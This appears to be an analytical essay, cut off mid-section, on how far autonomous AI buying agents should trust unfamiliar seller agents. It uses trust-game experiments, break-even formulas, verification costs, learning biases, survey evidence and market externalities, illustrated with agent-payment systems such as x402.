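# How much autonomous AI agents should trust unfamiliar agents in open markets

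## What does it mean for one AI agent to trust another it has never met?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision. By late 2026 those tasks include spending money. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to put a new shop online. The agent needs product photographs and finds another agent that offers a set but wants payment first. The two have never dealt with each other. The seller may send good pictures within seconds, send pictures copied from a photographer who will later want money from the shop, or send nothing. The shopkeeper's agent can pay, look into the seller first, or go elsewhere. It has to choose without asking the shopkeeper, who delegated the job to avoid such questions.

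Payment companies envision a similar situation. Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for payments between agents, on 10 June 2026. The company's example, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), was a merchant's agent that sets up a store's web presence by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages.

### Trust, trustworthiness and what can replace them

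An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the shopkeeper. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructing an agent to writing a contract, because nobody can spell out every case in advance. A shopkeeper who asks for good photographs at a low price has said nothing about unknown suppliers. The agent then falls back on the default set by its training or its developers, so that default decides many purchases that no human thought about.

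In an open market, agents can enter without a gatekeeper's approval, so strangers meet often. The buyer agent pays or delegates first and risks a loss, because the seller agent can then deliver or cheat.

Trust in a known party rests on evidence about that party, such as a delivery it made last month or a colleague's recommendation. Generalized trust is the willingness to deal with strangers without evidence about the particular stranger. Survey researchers measure it by asking people whether most people can be trusted or whether one cannot be too careful. An AI agent can express it as an estimate of the honest share, which is the proportion of possible counterparties that would deliver. A buyer's estimate of this share is written *p*.

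Trustworthiness is the other party's disposition to deliver even when cheating would be more profitable. Either trust or trustworthiness can exist without the other. A trusting buyer in a market full of cheats loses money, and a newcomer can be trustworthy but earn nothing because no buyer will try it. Both words describe conduct, so applying them to software implies nothing about whether it has feelings.

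A buyer agent need not rely on *p* alone. It can use verification, which means paying to check a counterparty's identity, claims or work before relying on them. It can also consult the seller's reputation, a record of past conduct that others use in deciding whether to deal with an agent. Public registries such as ERC-8004 try to give agents identities that these records can be attached to. However, an agent with a bad record can drop its identity and return under a new one (whitewashing), and one party can secretly run many identities (Sybil identities), often to fake ratings. A buyer can also reduce its possible losses without changing its beliefs about the seller. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the payment until the buyer accepts the work. A stake is money that the seller deposits and forfeits if someone finds it has cheated, and an exposure limit caps what the buyer can lose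 to one counterparty at one time.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the decider does not count. If the shopkeeper's agent tries an unknown seller and the pictures are good, the seller gains a first customer and later buyers may gain a record to go on, but the agent counts neither benefit. This is a reason to expect that agents, each looking after its own principal's money, will trust strangers too little. That conclusion may not follow, though, because a buyer that pays a cheat also keeps the cheat in business, which harms other buyers.

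### The trust game

Economists have a standard experiment for this situation, now usually called the trust game. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced it as the "investment game", with these steps:

1. Two players who do not know each other start with $10 each.
2. The first player sends any part of the $10, from nothing to all of it, to the second.
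3. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends.
4. The second player returns any part of the tripled sum, or none, and the game ends.

The amount sent measures trust and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. The design removed the usual reasons for behaving well. The pair interacted only once, so neither could build a reputation, and they could not sign a contract or threaten punishment. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* explains that the procedure was double-blind, which kept each player's decisions completely anonymous.

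If both players are purely self-interested, the second returns nothing, because returning money would gain them nothing. The first player can predict this and therefore sends nothing. Both have reasoned correctly, but each ends up with only $10. If the first player had sent everything, the pair would have had $40 between them, and an even split would have given each $20.

In the experiment, 30 of the 32 students who moved first sent money, $5.16 on average, and five sent all $10. Among the 28 second movers whose partner had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. On average, the first movers lost 50 cents. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that senders also lost money on average in many later experiments, and that if people saw trust purely as an investment, they would "keep making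 bad investments". People presumably trust for other reasons too, such as kindness or a sense of what they owe a stranger. Those are good reasons to risk one's own money, but weaker ones for an agent to risk its principal's, so it is not obvious that agents should copy the average human level of trust. Nor is it obvious that they should send nothing, as theory predicts people would.

A second round of the experiment bears more directly on *p*. New players first read a summary of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. Like an estimate of the honest share, it told them how people in that pool tended to behave but nothing about their own partner. First movers sent about as much as before, $5.36, but now made $1.10 on average. According to EconPort, most of the change came from second movers returning more. The samples were small and the difference in paybacks was significant only at the 10 per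 cent level, so I would treat this as weak evidence, but it hints that knowing how a population behaves can affect how trustworthy its members are. Researchers have since run the game with language models as players.

### The standing example

In the trust game, sending money makes the pair richer even if the second player keeps everything. Most real cheating is worse because it destroys value. The standing example, a set of payoffs that later calculations reuse, includes this loss. All payoffs are in the same unit, such as dollars, with no deal set at zero.

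If the seller agent delivers, it and the buyer agent each gain 10. If the seller cheats, the buyer loses 30 and the seller gains 20. Before dealing, the buyer can pay 2 for a check that always reveals a cheat.

| Buyer agent's choice | The seller is honest | The seller is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Deal without checking | buyer +10, seller +10 | buyer −30, seller +20 |
| Check, and deal only if the seller passes | buyer +8, seller +10 | buyer −2, seller 0 |
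| Decline | buyer 0, seller 0 | buyer 0, seller 0 |

An honest deal creates 20 in total and a dishonest one destroys 10. The buyer loses 30 in a bad deal and gains only 10 in a good one because a buyer can easily lose more than the price. In the case of the photographs, the shop pays for the pictures, takes down the pages that used them, and then settles with the photographer. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in a market. Their order matters more than their size. The seller gains more by cheating than by delivering, and a bad deal hurts the buyer more than a good one helps. Assuming a perfect check overstates the benefit of verification, since real checks miss things.

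If all sellers are self-interested, the logic of the trust game still applies. Every seller would cheat, because cheating earns it 20 and delivering earns it only 10. The buyer foresees a loss of 30 and declines to trade, and a check would cost it 2 and tell it nothing new. Strangers can start trading in a single round only if some sellers would deliver anyway, because of their training, their principal's instructions or something else. Whether trade happens then depends on how many such sellers there are and what the buyer believes about them.

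### Agents that buy from shops

News about "agentic commerce" mixes two kinds of trade, which Visa separates in a 2026 summary of its research with the data firm Artemis. In one, agents shop for a person and make purchases of ordinary consumer size. In the other, software pays other software, usually well under a dollar at a time.

Shopping agents are now a mass-market product, though still a young one. Meta's agent Muse can browse, choose and check out for a shopper, according to a September report (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). By October, Meta was telling investors that shopping was Muse's most common use and that purchases averaged over $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). Visa had announced live agent purchases with more than 30 European card issuers and merchants in July. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders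 in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, with an average order of $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

The growth started from a small base. Stripe, a large payment processor, recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for some part of shopping, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions for them.

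That survey concerns people's trust in their own agents. Shops worry instead about which agent is ordering, whom it acts for, and whether that person really told it to buy, as Birch breaks it down. Both differ from the problem of the photographs, because an established shop has a name, an address and the card networks' dispute rules behind it, so the buying agent seldom has to take a stranger's word. Muse seems to avoid the problem by design. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes an apparently leaked but unconfirmed instruction file, reported by the outlet State of Brand, under which Muse fills its top picks with well-known sellers and checks at most three web stores per request. If the file is accurate, one of the most widely used shopping agents already passes over strangers by default.

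### Agents that deal with other agents

Trade between agents looks much more like the trust game. On 30 June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened OKX.AI, a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other on their own (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). By October, a little-known tracking service, ASPERN's *Counterparty check*, had counted 411,801 jobs between agents on the blockchain Base, and about $1.0 million settled between agents in all.

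The most widely used payment method is x402, which the exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. In the sequence described in *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a buyer's software requests something, such as a page of data, and the server returns code 402 and a price. The buyer's software then repeats the request with a signed authorization to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator verifies the signature, records the payment on a blockchain, and pays the fee for doing so. Nearly all payments use USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

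No person approves the payment, and the facilitator never returns the money once it has passed it to the seller. The buyer agent is therefore in the first player's position, with no built-in way to get its money back if the data turn out to be junk. Visa adds that nobody has settled who should answer for an agent's bad purchase: the person who delegated it, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant. Most of the sums are small, however. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes research by the analytics firm Chainalysis which found that more than 87 per cent of x402 payments on Base were for less than 10 cents. Payments this small crudely limit the buyer's exposure, at least where the buyer does not go on to build something expensive on what it bought.

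The same research put cumulative x402 payments on Base at more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. In July the protocol's foundation launched with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. The payment count, however, is a poor guide to trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026, and checked whether each one reached anyone outside the payer's cluster of linked accounts. In 21 per cent of payments the money provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64 per cent stayed inside a linked cluster, which might be fakery or a platform's internal bookkeeping. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. The true independent total could be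 as high as $20.3 million, so it remains very uncertain.

Hodge estimated how much of the commerce comes from agents, since an ordinary script leaves the same trace. Removing self-payments and other suspicious flows from $52.7 million across three blockchains left about $25.6 million, of which between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent looked like the work of agents. That is roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The test may miss agents that keep buying one thing at one price, but the market would still be small after a generous correction for this.

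There are also few active sellers. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 services on Base in the main x402 catalogue, but these led to only 811 distinct payees, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. When they sent one simple request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 52 per cent replied with a working demand for payment. A buyer agent that picked a host at random would therefore have had about an even chance of finding one ready to trade, let alone an honest one.

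## How much trust pays best for a single agent?

If a buyer agent cares only about its own principal's money, whether it should deal with a stranger depends on how much it could gain or lose and on how many sellers are honest.

### Trusting without a check

Write *b* for the buyer's gain from an honest deal, *c* for its loss to a cheat and *p* for its estimate of the honest share. A buyer that deals without checking gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*, which averages out at *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Refusing gives zero. Trust therefore pays when

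*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

In the running example the gain is 10 and the loss is 30, so the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. If three out of four sellers are honest, the buyer only breaks even, because the loss from one cheat equals the gain from three good deals.

Dupont and Karpoff (2025) derive the same threshold in *A theory of social capital and trust* and conclude that no single standard of trust fits every transaction. Most people will walk into an unfamiliar barber's, since a bad haircut does little harm, but they want strong grounds for trusting a brain surgeon. The trust required depends on the ratio of loss to gain. An agent that pays 5 cents for data worth 15 cents, and can lose only the price, needs just one seller in three to be honest to break even. A developer therefore cannot sensibly set one required level of *p* for all of an agent's purchases.

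The agent also has to estimate *p*, but small errors near the threshold lose it little. If the true share is 0.72 and the agent believes it is 0.78, it will trust when it should refuse and lose an average of 1.2 per deal. If the true share is 0.5, wrongly trusting loses an average of 10 per deal. Dupont and Karpoff allow for human error by replacing the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve, which gives a buyer at the threshold an even chance of dealing. Software can apply the cut-off exactly, but that helps only to the extent that its estimate of *p* is accurate.

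### Refuse, check or trust

The buyer in the standing example can also pay *v* = 2 for a check that always reveals a cheat. It then gains *b* from honest sellers, avoids the others, and pays for the check either way, so it expects *pb* − *v*. This gives two comparisons:

- Checking beats refusing when *v* is less than *pb*, which at a price of 2 means *p* above 0.2.
- Checking beats blind trust when *v* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*, the average loss that the check prevents. At a price of 2 that means *p* below about 0.93.

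| Honest share *p* | Refuse | Check | Trust blindly | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −26 | refuse |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −10 | check |
| 0.75 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | check |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 6 | check |
| 0.98 | 0 | 7.8 | 9.2 | trust |

The threshold of 0.75 thus matters only to a buyer that cannot check. Between 0.75 and 0.93, blind trust is profitable, but checking is more profitable. At 0.5, a buyer that checks can still make a profit, while blind trust would lead to heavy losses.

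A more expensive check narrows this middle range from both ends. At a price of 5, the buyer should check only between 0.5 and 0.83. At 7.5, the range disappears, leaving the buyer to choose between trust and refusal. In general, the range disappears when *v* reaches *bc*/(*b* + *c*).

Checking is worthwhile over a wider range when the deal is larger. If all the payoffs are ten times larger and the check still costs 2, checking is worthwhile from 0.02 up to 0.99. If they are ten times smaller, the same check is never worth buying, because the buyer stands to gain only 1 and lose only 3. The threshold for blind trust stays at 0.75 in both cases because the ratio of loss to gain is the same. An agent should therefore check almost everyone before a large purchase and almost no one before a tiny one. At the scale of most x402 payments, a buyer that could gain or lose ten cents should never pay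 more than five cents for a check, however good it is, unless the result will also cover later purchases from the same seller.

### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks sometimes fail honest sellers (false alarms) and sometimes pass cheats (misses). Doctors have a theory for using such imperfect tests, because they too can hold back, test first or go ahead. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) review it for tuberculosis in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. A test is useful only when the disease is neither very unlikely nor very likely. If it is very unlikely, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and if it is very likely, even a negative result would not rule treatment out. The same formulas apply to the buyer agent if we replace disease with honesty and treatment with dealing.

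Say that a check still costs 2, but passes only 90 per cent of honest sellers and catches only 80 per cent of cheats. A buyer that relies on it expects

0.9 × 10*p* − 0.2 × 30(1 − *p*) − 2 = 15*p* − 8

This is above zero when *p* exceeds 0.53, and it beats blind trust when *p* is below 0.88. With a perfect check, both were true for *p* between 0.2 and 0.93, so these fairly ordinary error rates remove slightly more than half of that range.

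In a market with many cheats, the check's misses reduce its value more than its false alarms do. The check would be worth buying from *p* = 0.22 upwards if it only raised false alarms, but only from *p* = 0.5 if it only missed cheats. False alarms lose the buyer a few good deals, while the cheats that slip through make up a large part of the sellers who pass. At *p* = 0.4, for example, a seller that passes is honest with a probability of 0.75. That is the break-even point for blind trust, so the check would not help the buyer even if it were free. An agent choosing a verification service for a bad market should first ask how many cheats get past it.

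Doctors do not follow the computed rule closely. For tuberculosis that does not show up under the microscope, the calculated threshold for treatment is a 2 or 3 per cent probability of disease, yet most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 per cent. De Rooij and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by holding back. Something similar could easily happen with purchasing agents. A principal notices when its agent loses money to a cheat but seldom hears about the good deals its agent turned down, so complaints will push developers towards too much caution.

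### Why a refusal teaches the buyer nothing

So far *p* has been a given number, but in practice an agent has to learn it, and it finds out whether a seller delivers only by buying from that seller. An agent that trusts strangers too much will lose money on bad deals and lower its estimate, while one that trusts them too little will avoid dealing with them and never get the evidence that would correct its mistake.

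Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. A small calculation shows how quickly it can set in. Suppose that 90 per cent of sellers are honest, so that each blind deal in the standing example is worth 6 on average, and that no check is available. A new agent starts as if it had already seen five sellers, four of them honest, so its estimate is 0.8. After each deal, it adds the result to this count and recalculates the estimate.

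If its first real seller cheats, the count becomes four out of six, or 0.67. That is below 0.75, so the agent stops dealing with strangers for good. It also stops if the first seller delivers and the second cheats, because the count is then five out of seven, or 0.71. About 19 per cent of agents would therefore abandon a profitable market after one or two deals, even though each drew a reasonable conclusion from what it had seen.

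Better statistical methods do not remove the problem. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that the bias remains even when learners try the worse-looking option less often instead of dropping it. He also shows that most learners who use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, end up underestimating what an option is worth. A developer could run many copies of an agent and pool their results to get far more trials than any one person gets, but if all the copies stop sampling at the same threshold, the pooled estimate can get stuck there too.

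There is experimental evidence of the same thing in people. In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning had participants watch short videos of strangers and decide whether to trust each one in a game for money. Dean gives the figures in *The Trust Gap*. The 120 participants could keep €7.50 or hand it over, and a trustworthy partner would then return €15. The possible gain and loss were equal, so trusting paid on average if more than half the partners were trustworthy. Participants estimated that 52 per cent were, barely enough to make trust worthwhile, but the true share was 80 per cent.

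Some participants found out what a stranger would have done only when they chose to trust that stranger, as in ordinary life, while others found out every time. The group with full feedback raised its estimate to 71 per cent and handed over the money in 70 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that getting feedback only after trusting someone helps keep people's estimates low, but it does not explain why participants were too pessimistic before they had received any feedback.

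A cheap check protects well against the trap because it shows what a seller is like even when no deal follows. An agent that can check a seller at a cost of 2 keeps learning until its estimate drops below 0.2, whereas one that can only trust or refuse stops learning at 0.75. An agent without a check can get some of the same benefit by occasionally dealing with a stranger when its estimate is slightly too low to justify the deal, and treating the expected loss as the price of information.

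### What a first deal can lead to

Information about one particular seller can be worth much more than information about strangers in general. Suppose the buyer will need five similar orders, and a seller who delivers the first will deliver the rest. Making the first deal without a check then risks 30 to win 50, so it pays when *p* exceeds 30/80, or 0.375, half the threshold for a single deal. If the check costs 2, the buyer should check a stranger even if only one in twenty is honest.

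These figures assume that sellers' behavior does not change. A patient cheat may deliver a small order to win a large one, which is one reason to limit first deals. A seller agent may also behave differently after its developer updates the model. The more likely such changes are, the less a buyer can learn from a good first delivery.

A lasting relationship can also keep the buyer from looking for other suppliers. Toshio Yamagishi, a social psychologist, built a theory of trust around this point, first set out with Midori Yamagishi in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994). They distinguished trust from assurance, which a buyer has when a supplier would lose by cheating, for instance by forfeiting years of orders. Trust, in their sense, is a favourable judgement of a stranger about whom the buyer knows too little. People who face a risk of cheating tend to settle into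 closed circles of partners where they have assurance. This works well until better offers appear outside the circle. People who stay then miss those offers, and on this theory trust gives them the push they need to leave.

Reiersen (2019), in *Exchange networks, markets and trust*, expressed the argument as a formula. If a known partner offers a safe gain *s*, the expected gain from a stranger has to exceed *s* instead of zero, and the threshold for blind trust rises to (*c* + *s*)/(*b* + *c*). With a known supplier worth 4 per deal, the buyer in the standing example needs an honest share of 0.85 to justify a single order from a stranger. If it expects ten orders and can return to the old supplier after a bad start, 0.36 is enough. An agent that judges each purchase separately will therefore stay with familiar suppliers far too long. Meta's shopping agent Muse may be an example, if the leaked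 instructions that fill its top picks with well-known merchants are genuine. Muse has a good reason to prefer those merchants, but it will seldom find out what the others are like.

Survey evidence fits Yamagishi's theory but doesn't prove it. The theory assumes that closed circles matter more in Japan than in the United States, and so predicts that Americans will trust strangers more. Yamagishi's *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* cites national samples in which 47 per cent of Americans but only 26 per cent of Japanese chose the answer that "people can be trusted". The two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. Experiments test the mechanism more directly. In *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe found that in both countries uncertainty about partners drove people into committed relationships,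 and that people with high general trust formed them less often.

As *The Condition for Generous Trust* summarises the theory, people with high trust choose new partners by strict criteria and leave as soon as one betrays them, so this kind of trust is not credulity. Yet 66 per cent of the Japanese students Yamagishi asked thought that someone who regards everyone as a thief is smarter than someone who expects to meet no devils. Yamagishi (2011), *Trust and Social Intelligence*, argues the opposite. People who avoid strangers get no practice at judging them, so they choose badly when they do have to deal with one, which confirms their distrust. For an agent, this suggests that willingness to try strangers should grow together with skill at screening them, since more willingness without more skill would lose the principal money.

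### Trust and income in surveys

If trusting too much and trusting too little both cost people money, their incomes might reflect it. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso looked for this effect in European Social Survey data in their working paper *The Right Amount of Trust* (2009, revised 2014). Respondents answered the standard question about trusting most people on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most trusting. The main analysis covered 102,298 people in 32 countries between 2002 and 2010. The researchers compared household incomes within each country, adjusting for age, education, employment, attitudes to risk and other differences.

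Income rose with trust up to a level of 7 and then fell, slightly at first and sharply between 9 and 10. People at level 1 had incomes 14 per cent below those at the peak, a gap about as large as the premium for a college degree. People at level 10 had incomes 7.3 per cent below the peak. The peak was at a lower trust level in countries where people trusted each other less. In a separate survey of 38,991 people in Sweden, it was at 9. This pattern is what we would expect from the private threshold, since trust should pay better where more people deserve it.

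A further estimate allows the best level of trust to vary with the people someone deals with. It puts that level at 2.6 plus 0.8 times the country's average trust, or 6.6 in a country that averages 5. Because the trust scale ends at 10, this formula always gives a number above the average, so the typical person in every country would earn more by trusting more. For about half of the sample, the estimated loss from misplaced trust or distrust was under 1.6 per cent of income. For about a tenth, it was over 13 per cent, and these were mostly people with very low trust who lived among fairly trustworthy people. Too little trust generally cost more than too much, although the losses were similar in Greece and Turkey.

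As the hot stove effect predicts, a typical person trusts less than is most profitable. But the survey cannot show that trust caused the differences in income. Prosperous people may find it easier to trust because they can absorb a loss or because they live among people who treat them well. The authors reply that if income drives trust in one direction, this could explain the rising part of the curve or the falling part, but not both. That is fair, but the two parts could still have separate causes.

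They also tried to isolate inherited trust. They found each respondent's rank in the national distribution of trust, then replaced the respondent's answer with the one at the same rank among the children of emigrants from that country. Income still peaked at a high level of trust, 8.5. This adds little, because within a country the substitute rises and falls with the respondent's own answer, so whatever distorts that answer also distorts the substitute. The estimate of 6.6 uses the same method.

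Evidence on the supposed mechanism is also mixed. In the raw data, more trusting people reported that banks, repairers and shops had cheated them less often. The relation reversed only when the authors predicted each person's trust from how much freedom their manager gave them at work. They argued that trustworthy people get more freedom and expect others to be trustworthy too. That may be true, but the authors acknowledge that people with more freedom at work may also be better or worse at spotting a bad repair.

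The best evidence for a causal link comes from a laboratory trust game, in which Butler and colleagues found the same hump. The players' winnings could not have shaped the beliefs they brought to the game. Trusting too little and trusting too much therefore probably do cost people money, but the size of the losses in ordinary life remains uncertain.

An agent can't copy its level of trust from these results. Level 7 on the survey scale is not a probability of 0.7, and its closeness to the threshold of 0.75 in the standing example is a coincidence. The respondents also had courts, neighbours and shops that wanted their repeat business, which limited how much a stranger could harm them. An agent that pays an unknown seller through x402 has little of that protection, so its loss from a bad deal may be larger relative to its gain from a good one, which would make the best level of trust lower.

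## Does trusting strangers benefit others, and do agents do too little of it?

The thresholds so far are based only on the buyer's money. If trying a stranger mostly benefits other people, agents that each look after their own principal will do too little of it. Economists and sociologists have made versions of this argument since the 1960s, usually about whole societies rather than single purchases, and they disagree about it.

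### Where the claim comes from

Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, argued that moral codes partly fill the gap when a market fails to supply something people value. People who can rely on each other's word save the cost of guarantees and sanctions, and they make deals that they would otherwise give up. Arrow allowed that an employer can pay a trusted worker more, but he saw "some inconsistency in the very concept" of buying trust directly. Because trust has no price, a market may well supply too little of it.

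The sociologist James Coleman popularised the term social capital for the ties, norms and expectations that help people get things done together. *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (Coleman, 1988) describes New York's wholesale diamond trade, where a merchant will let another examine a bag of stones in private, with no insurance against their being swapped for fakes. Without this custom, the merchants would need expensive bonds and insurance, or could not trade at all.

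Coleman also argued that individuals acting for themselves produce too little social capital because it is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped to produce it. Putnam (1994), in *Social Capital and Public Affairs*, made the same argument, comparing social capital to clean air and safe streets. He and his colleagues had spent two decades studying Italy's 20 regional governments, which began work from 1970 with almost identical powers. The best governments were in regions with a strong civic life, which the researchers judged by such things as voter turnout, newspaper reading and membership of choirs and football clubs. Florentines join choirs because they enjoy singing, and trust is a by-product. The study is evidence that trust and good government go together, but not that people produce too little trust, a claim for which Putnam relied on the comparison with other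 public goods.

Fukuyama (1999), in *Social Capital and Civil Society*, called Coleman's argument "clearly wrong" because almost everyone needs other people's cooperation for selfish reasons and so has a motive to build social capital. He preferred the economist Partha Dasgupta's description of social capital as a private good with many externalities, some good and some bad. Puritans who dealt honestly with everybody benefited people outside their sect. The Mafia also depends on trust among its members, but that trust harms outsiders. Dasgupta (2005), in *The Economics of Social Capital*, adds that society wastes resources when people are honest only within their own group.

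Coleman's diamond merchants fit Fukuyama's view better than Coleman's own. They live in the same part of Brooklyn, attend the same synagogues and marry into each other's families, so a merchant who stole would lose far more than the stones were worth. The merchants get most of the benefit themselves, so they have good reason to keep the custom going. In Yamagishi's terms, they have assurance, which is nearly the opposite of trust in strangers. These writers give good reasons to expect trust to affect others, but they do not settle whether a buyer that meets a stranger in an open market is too cautious. That depends on how the buyer's decision affects each person.

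### The seller's gain

In the running example, suppose the honest share is 0.7 and no check is available. A buyer would expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 from trusting blindly, so it refuses. The seller would have gained 10 if honest and 20 if not, or 13 on average. The refusal therefore gives up an expected joint gain of 11.

The joint total is 20*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds 1/3, but the buyer profits only when *p* exceeds 0.75. Between these values, refusing saves the buyer money but leaves the pair poorer. Dupont and Karpoff also find, in a more general model, that a buyer that trusts somewhat more than is profitable raises the total gains from trade, though it runs a greater risk of being cheated.

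However, it matters a good deal whether cheats' gains should count, because they make up 6 of the 11. Without them, the joint total at 0.7 falls to 5, and the joint threshold rises to 30/50, or 0.6.

Economists usually add up everyone's gains and losses without asking who deserves them. If a buyer loses 30 and a cheat takes 20, they count a loss of 10, because the other 20 has only changed hands. Dupont and Karpoff count this way, and it is clearly right for some of what they define as cheating, which includes negligence. A barber who rushes a haircut annoys the customer but also saves time, which is a real gain.

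Deliberate fraud in an open market is different. Most people see no reason to weigh a thief's gains against the victim's loss, but even if those gains count as much as anyone else's, competition among cheats largely uses them up. If cheating pays 20, other cheats will spend time and money trying to get it, by setting up identities, faking ratings and copying honest sellers' listings. More will enter as long as an attempt pays more than it costs, so their spending eventually roughly equals what they take. Each bad deal then costs the world about 30. For markets with deliberate cheats, 0.6 is therefore the better figure, and the range in which refusal is a mistake shrinks from 42 percentage points to 15.

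Discounts can shrink it further. An honest seller about to lose a sale worth 10 has a reason to offer one. At *p* = 0.7, a discount of 3 raises the buyer's expected result from −2 to 1 and still leaves the honest seller with 7. Arrow stressed that markets fail because transactions are costly, and software agents can haggle at almost no cost. But a cheat can offer the same discount and still take 17, so the buyer may reasonably treat an unusually low price as a warning. Many sellers also do not haggle. An x402 server, for example, lists a price, and the buyer's software either pays it or does not buy.

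The stranger's gain may also come at someone else's expense, since an agent that passes over a stranger often buys from a supplier it knows. Suppose the known supplier offers the buyer a safe gain of 4 and earns 10 itself, for a certain total of 14. Leaving out cheats' gains, buying from a stranger creates more than 14 on average only if *p* exceeds 0.88, but the buyer will switch at 0.85. The buyer is then slightly too willing to trust strangers, because it ignores the known supplier's lost sale. The argument from the seller's gain is therefore convincing mainly for purchases that would not otherwise happen, or where the known supplier already has all the work it can handle.

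### What a first deal tells later buyers

For a buyer that plans five orders from one seller, the threshold for trying a stranger falls to 0.375. If five buyers place one order each instead, and the other four see how the first deal went, the total at stake for buyers is the same, so a trial still benefits the group above 0.375. But the first buyer takes the whole risk for one order, so its own threshold is 0.75.

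At an honest share of 0.7, the first buyer expects to lose 2, while each of the other four expects to gain 7 from watching. Each buyer therefore wants someone else to make the trial. The gap between the first buyer's interest and the group's widens as the market grows. With ten later buyers, a trial benefits the buyers as a group at any honest share above 0.21.

The benefit to later buyers makes a better case for the externality than the seller's gain does. It does not depend on how one counts a cheat's takings, and it remains even when the known suppliers are decent, since later buyers still gain from having another source. An individual agent can also do the least about this part of the externality, because a buyer acting alone cannot charge the others for what they learn.

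The seller can sometimes pay instead. Suppose the price is 20, a cheat keeps the money and sends something harmful, and an honest seller spends 10 to deliver an order. If the newcomer offers its first order free, a cheat gets no money from it. The honest seller loses 10 on that order but can earn 40 on the next four. The buyer's possible loss falls from 30 to 10 and its gain rises from 10 to 30, so it should accept if the honest share is above 0.25. Free samples would therefore solve much of the problem if cheats are impatient. They would not screen out a cheat willing to deliver one free order in return for four later chances to cheat.

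Later buyers also have to hear about the first deal, and the first buyer may not bother to publish an accurate report because it gains nothing by doing so. In this example, a good report is worth more than a bad one at 0.7, because the other buyers would have refused anyway and a warning saves them nothing. At 0.8, they would trust blindly, so exposing the cheats among the sellers would save each buyer an average of 6 per deal. The seller has to keep its name too, because a warning stops working once a cheat returns under a new identity.

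### Whether trust makes sellers more honest

If more buyers deal with strangers, a trustworthy newcomer can earn more, so newcomers have more reason to be trustworthy. Dupont and Karpoff model this by letting a seller invest in its own trustworthiness, for instance by building relationships that would suffer if it cheated. The more the seller gains from each honest deal, the more it invests.

In the paper's example, though, the return on further investment in trustworthiness first rises and then falls as buyers become more trusting. A more trustworthy seller wins business from hesitant buyers that it would otherwise have lost, but if buyers are ready to deal anyway, it gains hardly any extra business and mainly gives up chances to cheat.

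The model also assumes that a buyer knows how much the seller would suffer if it cheated, but a stranger in an open market may give no sign of this. If buyers trust every seller, an honest seller gets 10 from each buyer and a cheat gets 20, so each additional trusting buyer adds 10 to the advantage of cheating. Trust encourages honesty only if honest sellers receive more of it than cheats do.

In Dupont and Karpoff's account, an honest deal strengthens the wider community's norm of honesty, while a dishonest one weakens it and can start a "corruption trap", in which cheating leads to more cheating. They don't quantify these effects, but the standing example gives a rough idea of how much harm would reverse the argument. At its own threshold of 0.75, the buyer makes three good deals for every bad one, and the three honest sellers gain 30 between them. So if each paid cheat does more than 30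 of harm to other people, buyers that follow their own interest already trust strangers too much.

The next victim loses thirty, so the argument reverses if each successful cheat leads to more than one further success, whether by paying for new identities or by tempting imitators. Counting the value of first deals to later buyers would raise this threshold somewhat. It still doesn't look hard to exceed in a market where one person can run a thousand copies of a dishonest agent, so how quickly cheats multiply through imitation becomes a central question.

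### Cheap checks, and who pays for them

The analysis so far assumed that the buyer could only trust or refuse. Adding the option of a perfect check changes the expected results, shown here for an honest share of 0.7.

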